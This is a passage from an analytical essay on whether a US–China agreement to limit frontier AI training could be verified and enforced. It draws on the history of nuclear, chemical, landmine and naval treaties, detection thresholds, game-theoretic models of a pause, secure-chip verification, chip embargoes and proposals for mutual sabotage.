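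The treaty doesn't explain the whole difference between 25 and nine. Kennedy was describing a fear rather than making a careful forecast, many countries never wanted the bomb, and others felt safe under American protection. But the treaty gave governments some assurance about their neighbours. It also provided inspectors and a legal basis for pressing countries such as Taiwan and South Korea, which had started weapons programmes.

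Until the 1990s, nuclear inspectors mostly checked sites that governments had declared, and they missed a large secret programme that Iraq was running elsewhere. They discovered it after the Gulf War of 1991, and then obtained wider powers in many countries.

North Korea is the clearest failure of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It joined in 1985, and by 1992 inspectors had found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it admitted. The Clinton administration considered bombing its main nuclear site but feared a war that would devastate Seoul. In 1994 it negotiated a deal that froze plutonium production for about eight years. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of a second, secret programme based on uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

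North Korea therefore got its bomb, 14 years after the inspectors became suspicious. But the treaty survived. South Korea and Japan, which have the most to fear from a North Korean bomb, still have no nuclear weapons of their own. Their alliances with the United States also protect them, and they might have decided differently without that protection.

### Syria's chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans possession as well as use and gives inspectors the right to visit. Its members have destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. The United States was the last to finish, in 2023.

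Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when, in 2013, it killed hundreds of people near Damascus with sarin, a nerve agent. The United States threatened air strikes. Within weeks Syria joined the convention under a plan the United States had worked out with Russia. It then handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

Syria did not hand over all its chemical weapons. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. The United States fired 59 missiles at an air base, but Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. Syria also used chlorine, which is legal to own for ordinary purposes such as water treatment.

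Syria's government had far less sarin after 2013 than before, though its victims can hardly have felt that the ban was working. Without an agreement, the government would have kept the whole stockpile through years of civil war. The threat of force got most of the weapons out. Russia's protection made the rest much harder to deal with, and a country like China could resist pressure without a protector.

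### Landmines and a dangerous neighbour

Russia never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, so it did not cheat on the treaty when it used them in Ukraine. In 2025 Ukraine said it was suspending its participation in the treaty, and five other countries that border Russia (Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) gave notice that they were leaving it.

The Mine Ban Treaty fits the futility argument about states that refuse to join almost exactly. It restricted Russia's neighbours but not Russia. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012 and now has to replace any it needs.

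But they left legally, with six months' notice, and more than 150 countries stayed in, including Norway, which also borders Russia. Russian mines give a country no reason to lay its own if it has no hostile army next door. The treaty still protects civilians in most of the world, though it failed for the countries with the most reason to want mines.

### Do states only promise what costs them little?

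These cases are exceptions, since states keep most of their agreements most of the time. In the 1990s a group of scholars concluded from this that enforcement hardly matters. They thought violations came mostly from vague wording, a lack of money or administrative ability, or unexpected changes, and that governments could resolve them through discussion and technical help.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that high compliance may prove very little, because states choose which treaties to sign. They compare the optimists to a school board member who has cut the budget for orchestra rehearsals. She counts the mistakes at concerts, finds no more than in a district that rehearses properly, and decides that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that her orchestras now play easier music.

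Downs and colleagues measure the difficulty of a treaty by its "depth", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Their example has two countries that each charge 100% tariffs and can punish cheating by raising tariffs again. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits. In this example, the threat of two periods of punishment can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

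Many famous agreements are shallow by this standard. The SALT II treaty of 1979 let the United States and the Soviet Union increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%, roughly what both had planned. The START treaty of 1991 was deeper, cutting warheads by about 40%, but the Soviet Union was collapsing and its successor might have disarmed without it.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was more ambitious and had more compliance problems. Two American aircraft carriers exceeded the 33,000-ton limit for converted ships by about 3,000 tons. Japan cheated systematically, and one of its cruisers was 20% heavier than it had announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations. Downs and colleagues also cite the battleship Yamato, a poor example because Japan had already left the treaty when it started building the ship.

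They also count the Montreal Protocol as shallow, because most of the early cuts in CFCs came before governments ratified it. That view was reasonable in 1996, but it fits the later phase-out less well. By 2012 some Chinese factories could save money by breaking the rules, so the protocol was requiring something those companies would not have done voluntarily. Emissions still stayed far below their peak.

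The US–China channel for reporting AI incidents may well work without enforcement, because it doesn't require either side to slow down. For the same reason, its success would be poor evidence that China would comply with a limit on frontier training.

But Downs and colleagues conclude that deep agreements can still work if they have stronger enforcement, and they give trade as an example. Under the old world trade rules, states had authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made permission to retaliate nearly automatic. That system has since weakened because the United States blocked appointments to its appeals body, which stopped working in 2019.

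By the same reasoning, a shallow treaty can't hold back the honest parties much either. The danger comes from deep treaties with weak enforcement.

### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control has never worked and never can, because the more reason countries have to fight each other, the less interested they are in limiting their weapons. Friendly countries can easily agree to limits but don't need them. Trachtenberg (2025) points out in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that the United States has no use for an arms treaty with Britain or France.

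Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, applies this to China and Russia. He thinks both want to overturn the international order that the United States wants to preserve, so they won't accept limits on the weapons they need to do it. His main historical example is the 1972 treaty that restricted defences against ballistic missiles. American officials hoped that the Soviet Union would build fewer missiles if it didn't have to overcome American defences. But the largest Soviet build-up of missiles able to destroy American missiles came after the treaty.

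A related complaint is that democracies become attached to the negotiations themselves. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), where Dodge and Trachtenberg both work, says that Washington is slow to call out violations and keeps obeying agreements that others have broken. The US response under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles supports this. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, but didn't withdraw until 2019.

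The test ban is a difficult case for Gray, because Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed to it less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Bitter enemies can share an interest in avoiding fallout, an accidental war or a ruinous expense. Gray's defenders can answer that the test ban left the arms race untouched. That is true, but if they dismiss every agreement between enemies as trivial because enemies were able to reach it, no evidence could count against the paradox.

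An agreement's purpose also matters. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) notes that people with different aims, from preventive attack to total disarmament, can all claim to be pursuing arms control. Trachtenberg judges the 1972 treaty by whether it reduced the number of Soviet missiles, although it did not limit them. It was more successful at limiting missile defences, since neither side built a nationwide one while the treaty was in force.

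According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, working on restraint can be a cause of better relations between rivals as well as a result of them. The National Institute for Public Policy calls this hope fanciful. It is hard to tell who is right, because relations and agreements tend to improve at the same time and either could be causing the other. The arms control researcher Sibylle Bauer argues more modestly that exchanging information and building confidence are useful even when larger cuts are out of reach.

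For AI, Gray's argument is strongest when the danger is the rival state. If Washington mainly fears Chinese military AI and Beijing mainly fears American military AI, each has good reason to refuse a limit that leaves it weaker. Dodge and Hochberg add that the situation is worse than with missiles, because the same AI serves both the army and the economy. Loss of control over AI is more like fallout, which harms everyone regardless of who caused it. Gray's argument is a weaker objection to an agreement on that danger, provided that both governments believe it is real.

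### Which of these conditions does AI share?

The agreements that held up best had violations that outsiders could see. Besides the test ban and the Montreal Protocol, there was the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. American satellites spotted it in 1983, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and tore it down before it had ever worked. (We should be a little careful here, since the historical record leaves out any cheating that nobody discovered.)

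A large AI data centre is as conspicuous as a radar, but the work inside it is not. The New Indian Express remarks that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside just like one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. Research on better algorithms is closer to the germ weapons programme, which could also pass for civilian work. Secrecy can also work on a large scale. At one Soviet institute with 4,200 staff, only 30 had clearance to know that the work was for offensive weapons, according to the University of Maryland, though many of the others probably guessed.

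Detecting a violation isn't enough to stop it, as Versailles and North Korea showed. The other parties also need time to respond, and in most of these cases they had plenty. North Korea tested its first bomb 14 years after it was first suspected of cheating, and the Soviet Union never gained a clear military advantage from its biological weapons. The quickest gain came from the 1961 nuclear tests, with which the Soviet Union broke off a testing moratorium, but they gave it a lead of only months in a contest that lasted decades.

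The biggest uncertainty in applying this history to AI is probably how quickly a breakout would give the cheating state an advantage. AI would resemble most of the cases above if a breakout took years to produce a modest lead, but none of them would be a good guide if it led to superintelligence in a few months.

An agreement also needs a response to cheating that the other parties are willing to use. The United States could answer the Soviet tests by testing again. It could not bomb North Korea without risking Seoul, and China is far more dangerous to attack than North Korea was. But if China cheated, the United States could respond without attacking. American companies that had paused could start again, and sooner if they had stayed ready, as the military chiefs demanded for nuclear testing in 1963.

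Resuming the race in response to Chinese cheating works if the aim of the agreement was to keep China from gaining a military advantage. If the aim was to prevent loss of control, the threat to resume the race may deter China from cheating, but carrying it out only adds a second dangerous project.

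## Could secret AI development be detected in time?

A country can respond to a breakout only if it notices one in time. In 1963 negotiators got around this problem by banning only the nuclear tests they could detect from a distance. An AI agreement could also restrict only what outsiders can detect, so its scope would depend on which parts of AI development they can see.

The MIRI draft agreement of November 2025 would limit research and large training runs. It is a good test case because it specifies what inspectors would count and where. It is only a proposal, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it is missing.

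### From the chip factory to the training run

Inspection would begin with chip production, which depends on a few companies besides TSMC. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies supply most of the fast memory. Under the draft, inspectors would track every new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. They would need the same access to China's smaller chip industry.

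Chips already sold are harder to account for. Each government would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025) and move it to a facility that inspectors can visit. Owners could keep their chips and still use them remotely.

New training runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal. The limit would be 10^23 for further training of models that existed before the agreement, because many of those models are already strong and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Any run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would see the code and training data first. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a cluster too small to require registration would be of little use for a banned run.

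Larger unregistered clusters would be easier for outsiders to find. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find 100,000 chips easily and 10,000 without much trouble. They are unsure about 1,000 and think that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Large clusters are easier to find partly because they use more electricity. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so 10,000 draw about 13. Only about 500 data centres in the world had a capacity above 10 megawatts, according to a 2023 estimate, and an intelligence agency could check that many.

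*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes other sources of evidence, including satellite and infrared images, documents from companies that supply data centres, and visits to suspicious sites. Whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could expose small clusters as well as large ones. The MIRI draft would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum.

Inspectors at a registered data centre would have to tell training from ordinary use. They could measure power, heat and network traffic, or ask the operator to declare each job and then re-run a few to see whether the results match. They could also restrict the cables between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than answering users' questions does. A data centre with slow connections can serve users but can't easily train a large model. If none of this gave enough assurance,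 the operator would have to switch the chips off, which inspectors can check with very little technology.

Inspectors already do similar work in other fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, and American regulators keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Governments also have the satellites, spies and sales records they would need to look for hidden data centres. For AI, they still lack an international register, a right of access, and a secure way to monitor chips remotely. Scher and colleagues think it will take two to five years to develop chips that can reliably report on their own use even if a state tries to interfere with them.

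Under the draft's rules for surprise visits, a country that suspected a secret site could request an inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of approval. But the visit would need unanimous approval from a council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either could block a visit to its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies.

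### Is AI too general to inspect?

Dodge and Hochberg think that inspecting AI is impossible in principle. Arms control counts weapons and caps their number, and they call it a category error to treat AI this way, because the same model can write a legal brief, draft phishing emails and help design a protein "with no inspectable change in inventory". In their view, countries compete over chip time, model weights, skilled people and electricity, and inspectors can't cap any of these. They add that companies' secrecy about their models rules out effective checks.

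Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain in *Dual Use Deception* that nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states trying to limit a costly arms competition don't want to lose the civilian benefits. This dilemma is unusually sharp for AI because a data centre looks the same from outside whatever it is running.

Better algorithms make secret AI development harder to detect over time. Scher and colleagues accept an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 10^23 in two years and 10^22 in four. A single invention can also cut the requirement suddenly, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did by about sevenfold. Chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. If both trends continued, the electricity needed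 to train a model of a given ability would fall almost fivefold a year, making secret training increasingly hard to detect from its power use.

The strength of the objection depends on what the agreement limits. The legal brief example concerns the use of a finished model. Nobody could inspect every use of AI in a country, but enforcing a limit on very large training runs doesn't require that. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are and whether anyone is training on them. Facilities that look similar from outside are less of a problem if inspectors can go inside, but a government has to let them in.

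Smaller training runs are harder to check. Scher and colleagues estimate, on somewhat optimistic assumptions about chip speed, that a thousand H100s could reach the MIRI draft's limit in about 12 days, and they aren't sure that anyone could find a cluster of that size. The resulting model would still be well behind today's frontier, so this gap in detection isn't urgent, but it would matter more every year if algorithms kept improving. An agreement that limited only runs on tens of thousands of chips would be easier to verify than the MIRI draft, though it would also allow more training.

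Checking what people do with existing models is harder still. In 2025 Scher and colleagues could largely set this problem aside, because the models of the time didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. In August 2026 IFP reported that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expected to fully automate AI research by 2028. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models had improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. So a data centre that only runs existing models may be helping to develop the next model. Its power use and network traffic probably wouldn't show whether it was serving customers or automated researchers.

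Research on algorithms leaves even less physical evidence. Scher and colleagues propose that officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This may be feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff between them, and perhaps a few hundred of those are critical to frontier development. A secret project that needed many of them would probably attract attention. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

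Amodei's proposed "speed limit" on AI that improves itself may be the hardest control to verify. He models it on the SALT agreements, but The New Indian Express points out that those capped missiles, which satellites can count. Nobody has built an instrument that measures how fast an AI improves itself. Outside evaluators with employee-like access could judge the rate, but China would have to admit them too.

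### How certain does detection have to be?

Verification can deter a government from cheating on an AI treaty if it makes cheating too risky to be worthwhile. Critics of these treaties often write as if it had to catch every violation.

Suppose a government that keeps an agreement gets 0. If it cheats and nobody notices in time, it gains G. If the others catch it in time, it loses L, which includes whatever penalties they can impose. If the chance of getting caught is p, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. This is negative, so the government is better off complying, when

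p > G / (G + L).

If G is 4 and L is 6, the threshold is 40%. Several weak detection methods can reach that together. Five independent methods, each with a 10% chance of exposing the cheater, would have a combined chance of about 41%. Real methods overlap, however, and whatever hides a project from one may hide it from others.

The chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises with G, the gain from cheating. If G were 54 instead of 4, the others would need a 90% chance of catching the cheater. A government that expects superintelligence to bring permanent dominance will therefore be hard to deter, unless it also fears losing control of what it builds, because that fear lowers G.

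Aarne and Petrie (2025) do a similar calculation in *Part III* of a series on chips that can prove how their owners use them. Their calculation depends on the cheater's chance of winning the race that follows. They value keeping the agreement at 1, winning at 1.5, and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. If the race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, its expected value is 1.35 times the chance of winning, so cheating is worthwhile only if that chance is above 74%. Quick detection would keep the chance closer to 50%, because the other side could start racing almost at once.

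This result depends heavily on how much winning is worth. If winning were worth 2, a 56% chance would make cheating attractive. Aarne and Petrie also concede that governments would probably prefer defeat by a rival to a catastrophe, which makes racing somewhat more tempting than in their calculation.

In both calculations, detection counts only if it comes early enough. If monitoring has a 5% chance of exposing a violation each month, it has a 46% chance over a year but only 26% over six months. If deterrence requires a 40% chance of detection, this monitoring would deter a breakout that takes a year but not one that takes six months.

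### Why a pause gets harder to verify

Gan builds this time limit into a game between a leading country and a follower six months behind. They agree to stop capability research for 36 months while safety research continues. A follower that cheated from the start would need 12 months to catch up, just as it would if the leader had halted alone. But both countries keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later can go faster. If it started two years into the pause, it would need only 5.74 months to catch up, even though the visible gap hadn't changed.

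Each government values joint restraint at 2.5, an unanswered breakout at 3.2, an open race at 1, and waiting while the rival advances at 0.6. A government that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if the other side catches it and resumes racing. The formula above gives a detection threshold of 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

The faster a cheater could catch up, the more intensive monitoring has to be to have a 32% chance of exposing it first, and the more it costs. Both countries accept the cost only while the agreement is still worth more to them than an open race:

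| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Average months to expose cheating, if monitoring is just enough to deter it | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs (open race = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

The value falls to 1 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time passes 6.89 months. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but each country would pay more for it than the agreement was worth. Other assumptions move the date a great deal:

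| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Both do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | never |

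Equal safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, and so more valuable to both countries. They will then pay for more monitoring and have less to gain from cheating. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could hold until too little of the pause remained for a cheater to catch up before the scheduled restart.

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration and has no evidence for them. The game also assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm, that both countries accept its findings, and that the honest country can fully restore its position by restarting. The leader could cheat as well, and Gan assumes that it would always need 12 months to gain a decisive advantage. If that time also shrank as compute grew, the agreement would last only until month 12.4. Even when an agreement can hold, both countries might race instead, because that outcome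 is also stable.

Whether the agreement holds also depends on how dangerous a race would be, but more danger does not always help. The game assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. In Gan's more pessimistic simulation of AI development, the chance is 80%, and the leader would be too frightened to resume racing after it caught the follower cheating. The threat to resume would therefore not deter cheating. Six months of safety research would reduce the danger enough to make the threat believable, but the agreement could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version of the simulation, where a race carries a 28% risk, the pause is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately.

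Governments could slow the fall in catch-up time by limiting the supply of chips. Catch-up time falls in the game only because compute keeps growing, and the MIRI draft would allow the United States and China to cap annual chip production for much the same reason. Gan also assumes that capability research stops. If secret or permitted research produced better algorithms during the pause, a cheater could catch up sooner than the table shows.

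A 32% chance of detection may deter a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but a government that tried anyway would succeed about two times in three. That is a serious problem if a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be a disaster for everyone. Catching 90% of breakouts at the start of the pause would require monitoring about six times as intensive. Under Gan's assumptions, this would lower each country's payoff by 5.2, while the agreement is worth only 1.5 more than a race. A government that put a much higher value on avoiding catastrophe might still accept that loss.

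### The danger of opening up

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, but a government may worry more about what the inspectors would learn. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. A state could prove that it was complying by letting its rival inspect, so fear of cheating can't be the only obstacle. But the rival would also see other things, such as the weak points of a military base.

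A workable agreement must give inspectors enough access to make cheating likely to be detected, while letting the inspected state keep enough secret to stay safe. Sometimes no level of access does both, because any access that would reassure the inspectors' government would also reveal enough to tempt that government to exploit it.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three contests that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to make sure Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which governments could monitor through espionage instead of inspections. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor without entering the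 other's territory.

The third case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's government no longer had weapons programmes to hide, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use the information to overthrow it. Other governments took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the 2003 war. If China vetoed a visit to a suspicious data centre, that would be some evidence of cheating, but China might instead be protecting military secrets.

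An AI company's secrets are easy to carry away. A stolen file of model weights gives a rival the whole model, and an inspector who reads training code may learn methods that took years to develop. Leaks from inspections could even defeat their purpose by shortening the time available to respond to a breakout, because in Gan's model a follower that learns more from the leader catches up faster.

The location of data centres is sensitive too. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in knowing where chips are, because this makes them easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement. A government that fears an attack would see this as a reason to refuse, although rivals probably already know where its largest data centres are. The draft would allow less physical access and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites, but Scher and colleagues worry that other countries might find these exceptions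 unfair.

### Checks that reveal less

Researchers are trying to design checks that answer one narrow question and disclose little else. IFP describes four:

- Meters in a data centre record things like power draw and work out what type of job is running, without sending sensitive information outside.
- Secure components in the chips confirm specific facts about how the owner has used them. Nvidia already sells chips with a basic version of this technology.
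- An automatic system re-runs a small sample of jobs and checks that they match what the operator declared, without showing the other side the data.
- An AI system that both sides trust reads the confidential material, reports only whether anyone has broken the agreement, and then wipes its memory.

None of these is mature, and IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on the technology.

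Aarne and Petrie have studied the secure chips in most detail. A separate processor next to each AI chip could prove that a training run had followed agreed safety rules, or could block a forbidden job. Two rivals would find it hard to trust the same device, so they could design it together, or each could supply its own processor and have the chip lock itself if the processors' results differed. An international body would also test a random sample of finished devices. If it tested one in every thousand, it would have a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 tampered devices.

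Aarne and Petrie see a drawback to chips that block forbidden jobs instead of only reporting them. If one country found a way around the block, its rivals' chips would still be locked, so it could gain a larger lead. With reporting alone, everybody could start racing as soon as the agreement collapsed. Older chips would lack the new processor that either approach needs, so governments would have to keep track of them by other means.

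IFP wants the American government and AI companies to build a pilot data centre that outsiders can verify, and to hold a competition in which teams sign mock agreements about how they will use their chips. Teams would win prizes for cheating without getting caught and for catching other teams that cheat. The competition would give the first real evidence of how likely detection is, a figure that Gan and the other modellers have had to assume.

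Until the technology is ready, the crudest agreements are the easiest to verify. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is switched off, and can probably confirm that nobody is using it for a very large training run, but they can't yet confirm that a company is improving its models at an agreed pace. IFP warns that "pacing" could therefore become a euphemism for pausing. If secure chips are two to five years away, an agreement signed now would have to begin with foreign inspectors on site and extensive intelligence work. In Gan's example, this early period leaves the most time to respond, but it would also require the kind of access that governments are most reluctant to give, according to Coe and Vaynman.

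## What could be done about a country that cheats or refuses to join?

Inspectors can report a violation, but somebody else has to respond to it. In January 1961 Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US government's arms control agency, published an article in Foreign Affairs called "After Detection—What?". Most of the debate about a nuclear test ban concerned how to detect secret tests. Iklé pointed out that even near-certain detection won't deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". He had made a similar argument for RAND in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960).

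His point is easy to add to the earlier calculation of when cheating pays. Suppose the others catch a cheater with probability p and then respond with probability r. Complying is better if

pr > G / (G + L),

where G is the gain from cheating and L is what the response costs the cheater. If G is 4 and L is 6, the threshold is 40%. Inspectors who catch 90% of violations don't deter anyone if the cheater thinks there is only a 30% chance of a response, because 0.9 × 0.3 is 27%.

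Iklé also thought the usual military response was too weak. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains that Iklé distinguished "restorative" measures, which bring back the situation that would have existed without the treaty, from punitive ones, which leave the cheater worse off than that. A cheater who expects only restoration can reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". L in the formula is then zero, so no amount of detection is enough to deter cheating. But this assumes the cheater got nothing out of the agreement, and a government that fears an open AI race loses something when the race restarts.

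Iklé expected economic sanctions to work better on cautious governments than on adventurous ones, and thought the injured country might drop them to protect other interests. Roberts adds that many members of a large treaty won't help to enforce it if the cheating doesn't threaten them. Middle Eastern countries took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, for example, nor did East Asian countries take much in Iraq's. More countries might help to stop an uncontrolled superintelligence, because it would threaten everyone, but a secret Chinese military lead would mostly worry the United States and its allies.

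Other countries also have to believe the accusation. In the 1980s the Reagan administration failed to persuade many allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Evidence of a secret training run would probably come from spies too, and the US government might not want to publish it.

### Resuming development

The simplest response to a cheater is to stop complying and resume development. The United States could do this without an ally's help or a vote in an international council, and without convincing anyone else that the evidence of cheating was good.

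If the danger is loss of control, however, resuming development adds to it. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might have to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Iklé's punitive option would increase the danger further, because the injured country would race harder than it would have done without a treaty.

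Scher and colleagues also consider having governments scrap the chips along with the factories. A cheater might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give other countries plenty of time to intervene. But the world would lose the AI services it already uses, so the draft agreement keeps the chips and relies on inspection.

### Withholding chips and equipment

The United States and its allies could also refuse to sell the cheater any more chips, or the machines for making them. World AI compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a country that had been keeping pace and then got no new chips would have about 45% less compute after six months than it would otherwise have had, and 70% less after a year. Because an embargo would take nothing away at first, it is a much better answer to a slow breakout than to a fast one.

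The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips gives some idea of the effect of restricting access to chips. It covers foreign data centres that supply a lot of compute to Chinese companies, and adds licence requirements for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution* reported that an index of Chinese technology shares had fallen 13% in two weeks. Some of the fall may have been due to a spying scandal involving a company that rented chips to Alibaba.

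The main weakness of an embargo is that it gives its target a reason to make its own chips. The Carnegie Endowment notes that China's policy of doing so long predates the American controls, and that Beijing has signalled it will make customers keep buying from Huawei. According to *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026), Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips for 2026 after Washington reopened sales, but their government indicated that it would approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances. An embargo is a weaker threat to a government that is already turning the chips down, even if its companies badly want them.

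### Trading chips for a deal

The legal scholar Peter Salib would use this kind of pressure to get an agreement in the first place. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026), written with the philosopher Simon Goldstein, he argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI if it wants a deal that binds both countries. Restricting China's access to chips is the obvious way to do this. Their earlier article, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), called collaboration the rational American response to China's progress.

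The RAND model helps explain both halves of the proposal. In the earlier example, where winning is worth 10 and losing 2, an equal slowdown left China with a 20% chance of winning and an expected value of 3.6. An open race was worth 5.2 to China before subtracting the shared harm from racing. A Chinese government that saw little danger in racing would therefore refuse the slowdown.

Now suppose throttling would leave China with a 15% chance of winning a race. Racing is then worth at most 3.2 to China, so it prefers even second place. But such a deal lasts only as long as the threat of throttling does. Once China could make enough good chips to raise its chance of winning well above 20%, it would want to leave.

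A ceiling on capabilities, which would let China catch up, might last longer. If it gave each country an even chance, it would be worth 6 to China, more than an open race. The United States would be harder to persuade. It would win a throttled race 85% of the time, which is worth 8.8 to it before the shared cost, so it should accept parity, also worth 6 to it, only if it puts that cost above 2.8. The better throttling works, the less reason Washington has to give it up, unless it seriously fears what the race might produce.

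So far American governments have not used chips this way. Trump let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in return for 25% of the revenue, and the Carnegie Endowment saw no sign that he had received anything from China. Amodei wants to keep the export controls even while coordinating with Beijing on safety, which leaves Washington less to offer. A bill that a House committee advanced in January 2026 would let Congress block licences for chip exports, which would make a threat to withhold chips more believable but weaken any promise to supply them.

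Beijing may also see any such offer as a trap. When an American columnist mentioned Cold War nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing, the counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union" (Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*). In Global Times' *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, says American AI companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". This is the futility argument from China's side, and a threat to throttle Chinese AI would not weaken it.

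### Trade penalties

Tariffs and financial sanctions can hurt a whole economy, so they don't depend on the target needing American chips. They have sometimes helped. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated the 1994 deal with North Korea, said sanctions were instrumental in getting its leaders to accept what Washington wanted.

China is much better able to retaliate. GZERO Media describes China's retaliation in the 2025 trade war as massive and effective, and says Trump backed down. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of trade disruption has since been reshaping American policy on chips. An American president would probably hesitate to start another trade war over a disputed data centre. But China's ability to retaliate also gives it a way to punish the United States for cheating, which an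 agreement between the two would also need.

### Sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, proposed that rival countries restrain each other's AI development by threatening sabotage. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Schmidt had opposed the pause proposed in 2023 because he thought it would help China. MAIM does not require rivals to trust each other or sign an agreement.

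They start from the assumption that no great power would sit still while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. It would try to disable the project first. If both sides know this, neither has much to gain from a bid for dominance. The sabotage would escalate in steps:

1. covert operations, such as quietly spoiling a training run
2. open cyberattacks
3. physical attacks on data centres
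4. wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI

To keep this stable, governments would tell each other in advance what they would respond to, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. The clearest trigger for a response would be an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems do AI research without humans involved.

Several critics doubt that a government would know when to sabotage a rival's AI project. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by a MIRI researcher, observes that AI takes over research gradually, so a country can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. It adds that the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections it is hard to know when to carry out the threat. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts AI sabotage with nuclear deterrence,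 where the attack that triggers retaliation is unmistakable. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a government that can't see its rival's progress may attack too late, or attack a project that posed no threat.

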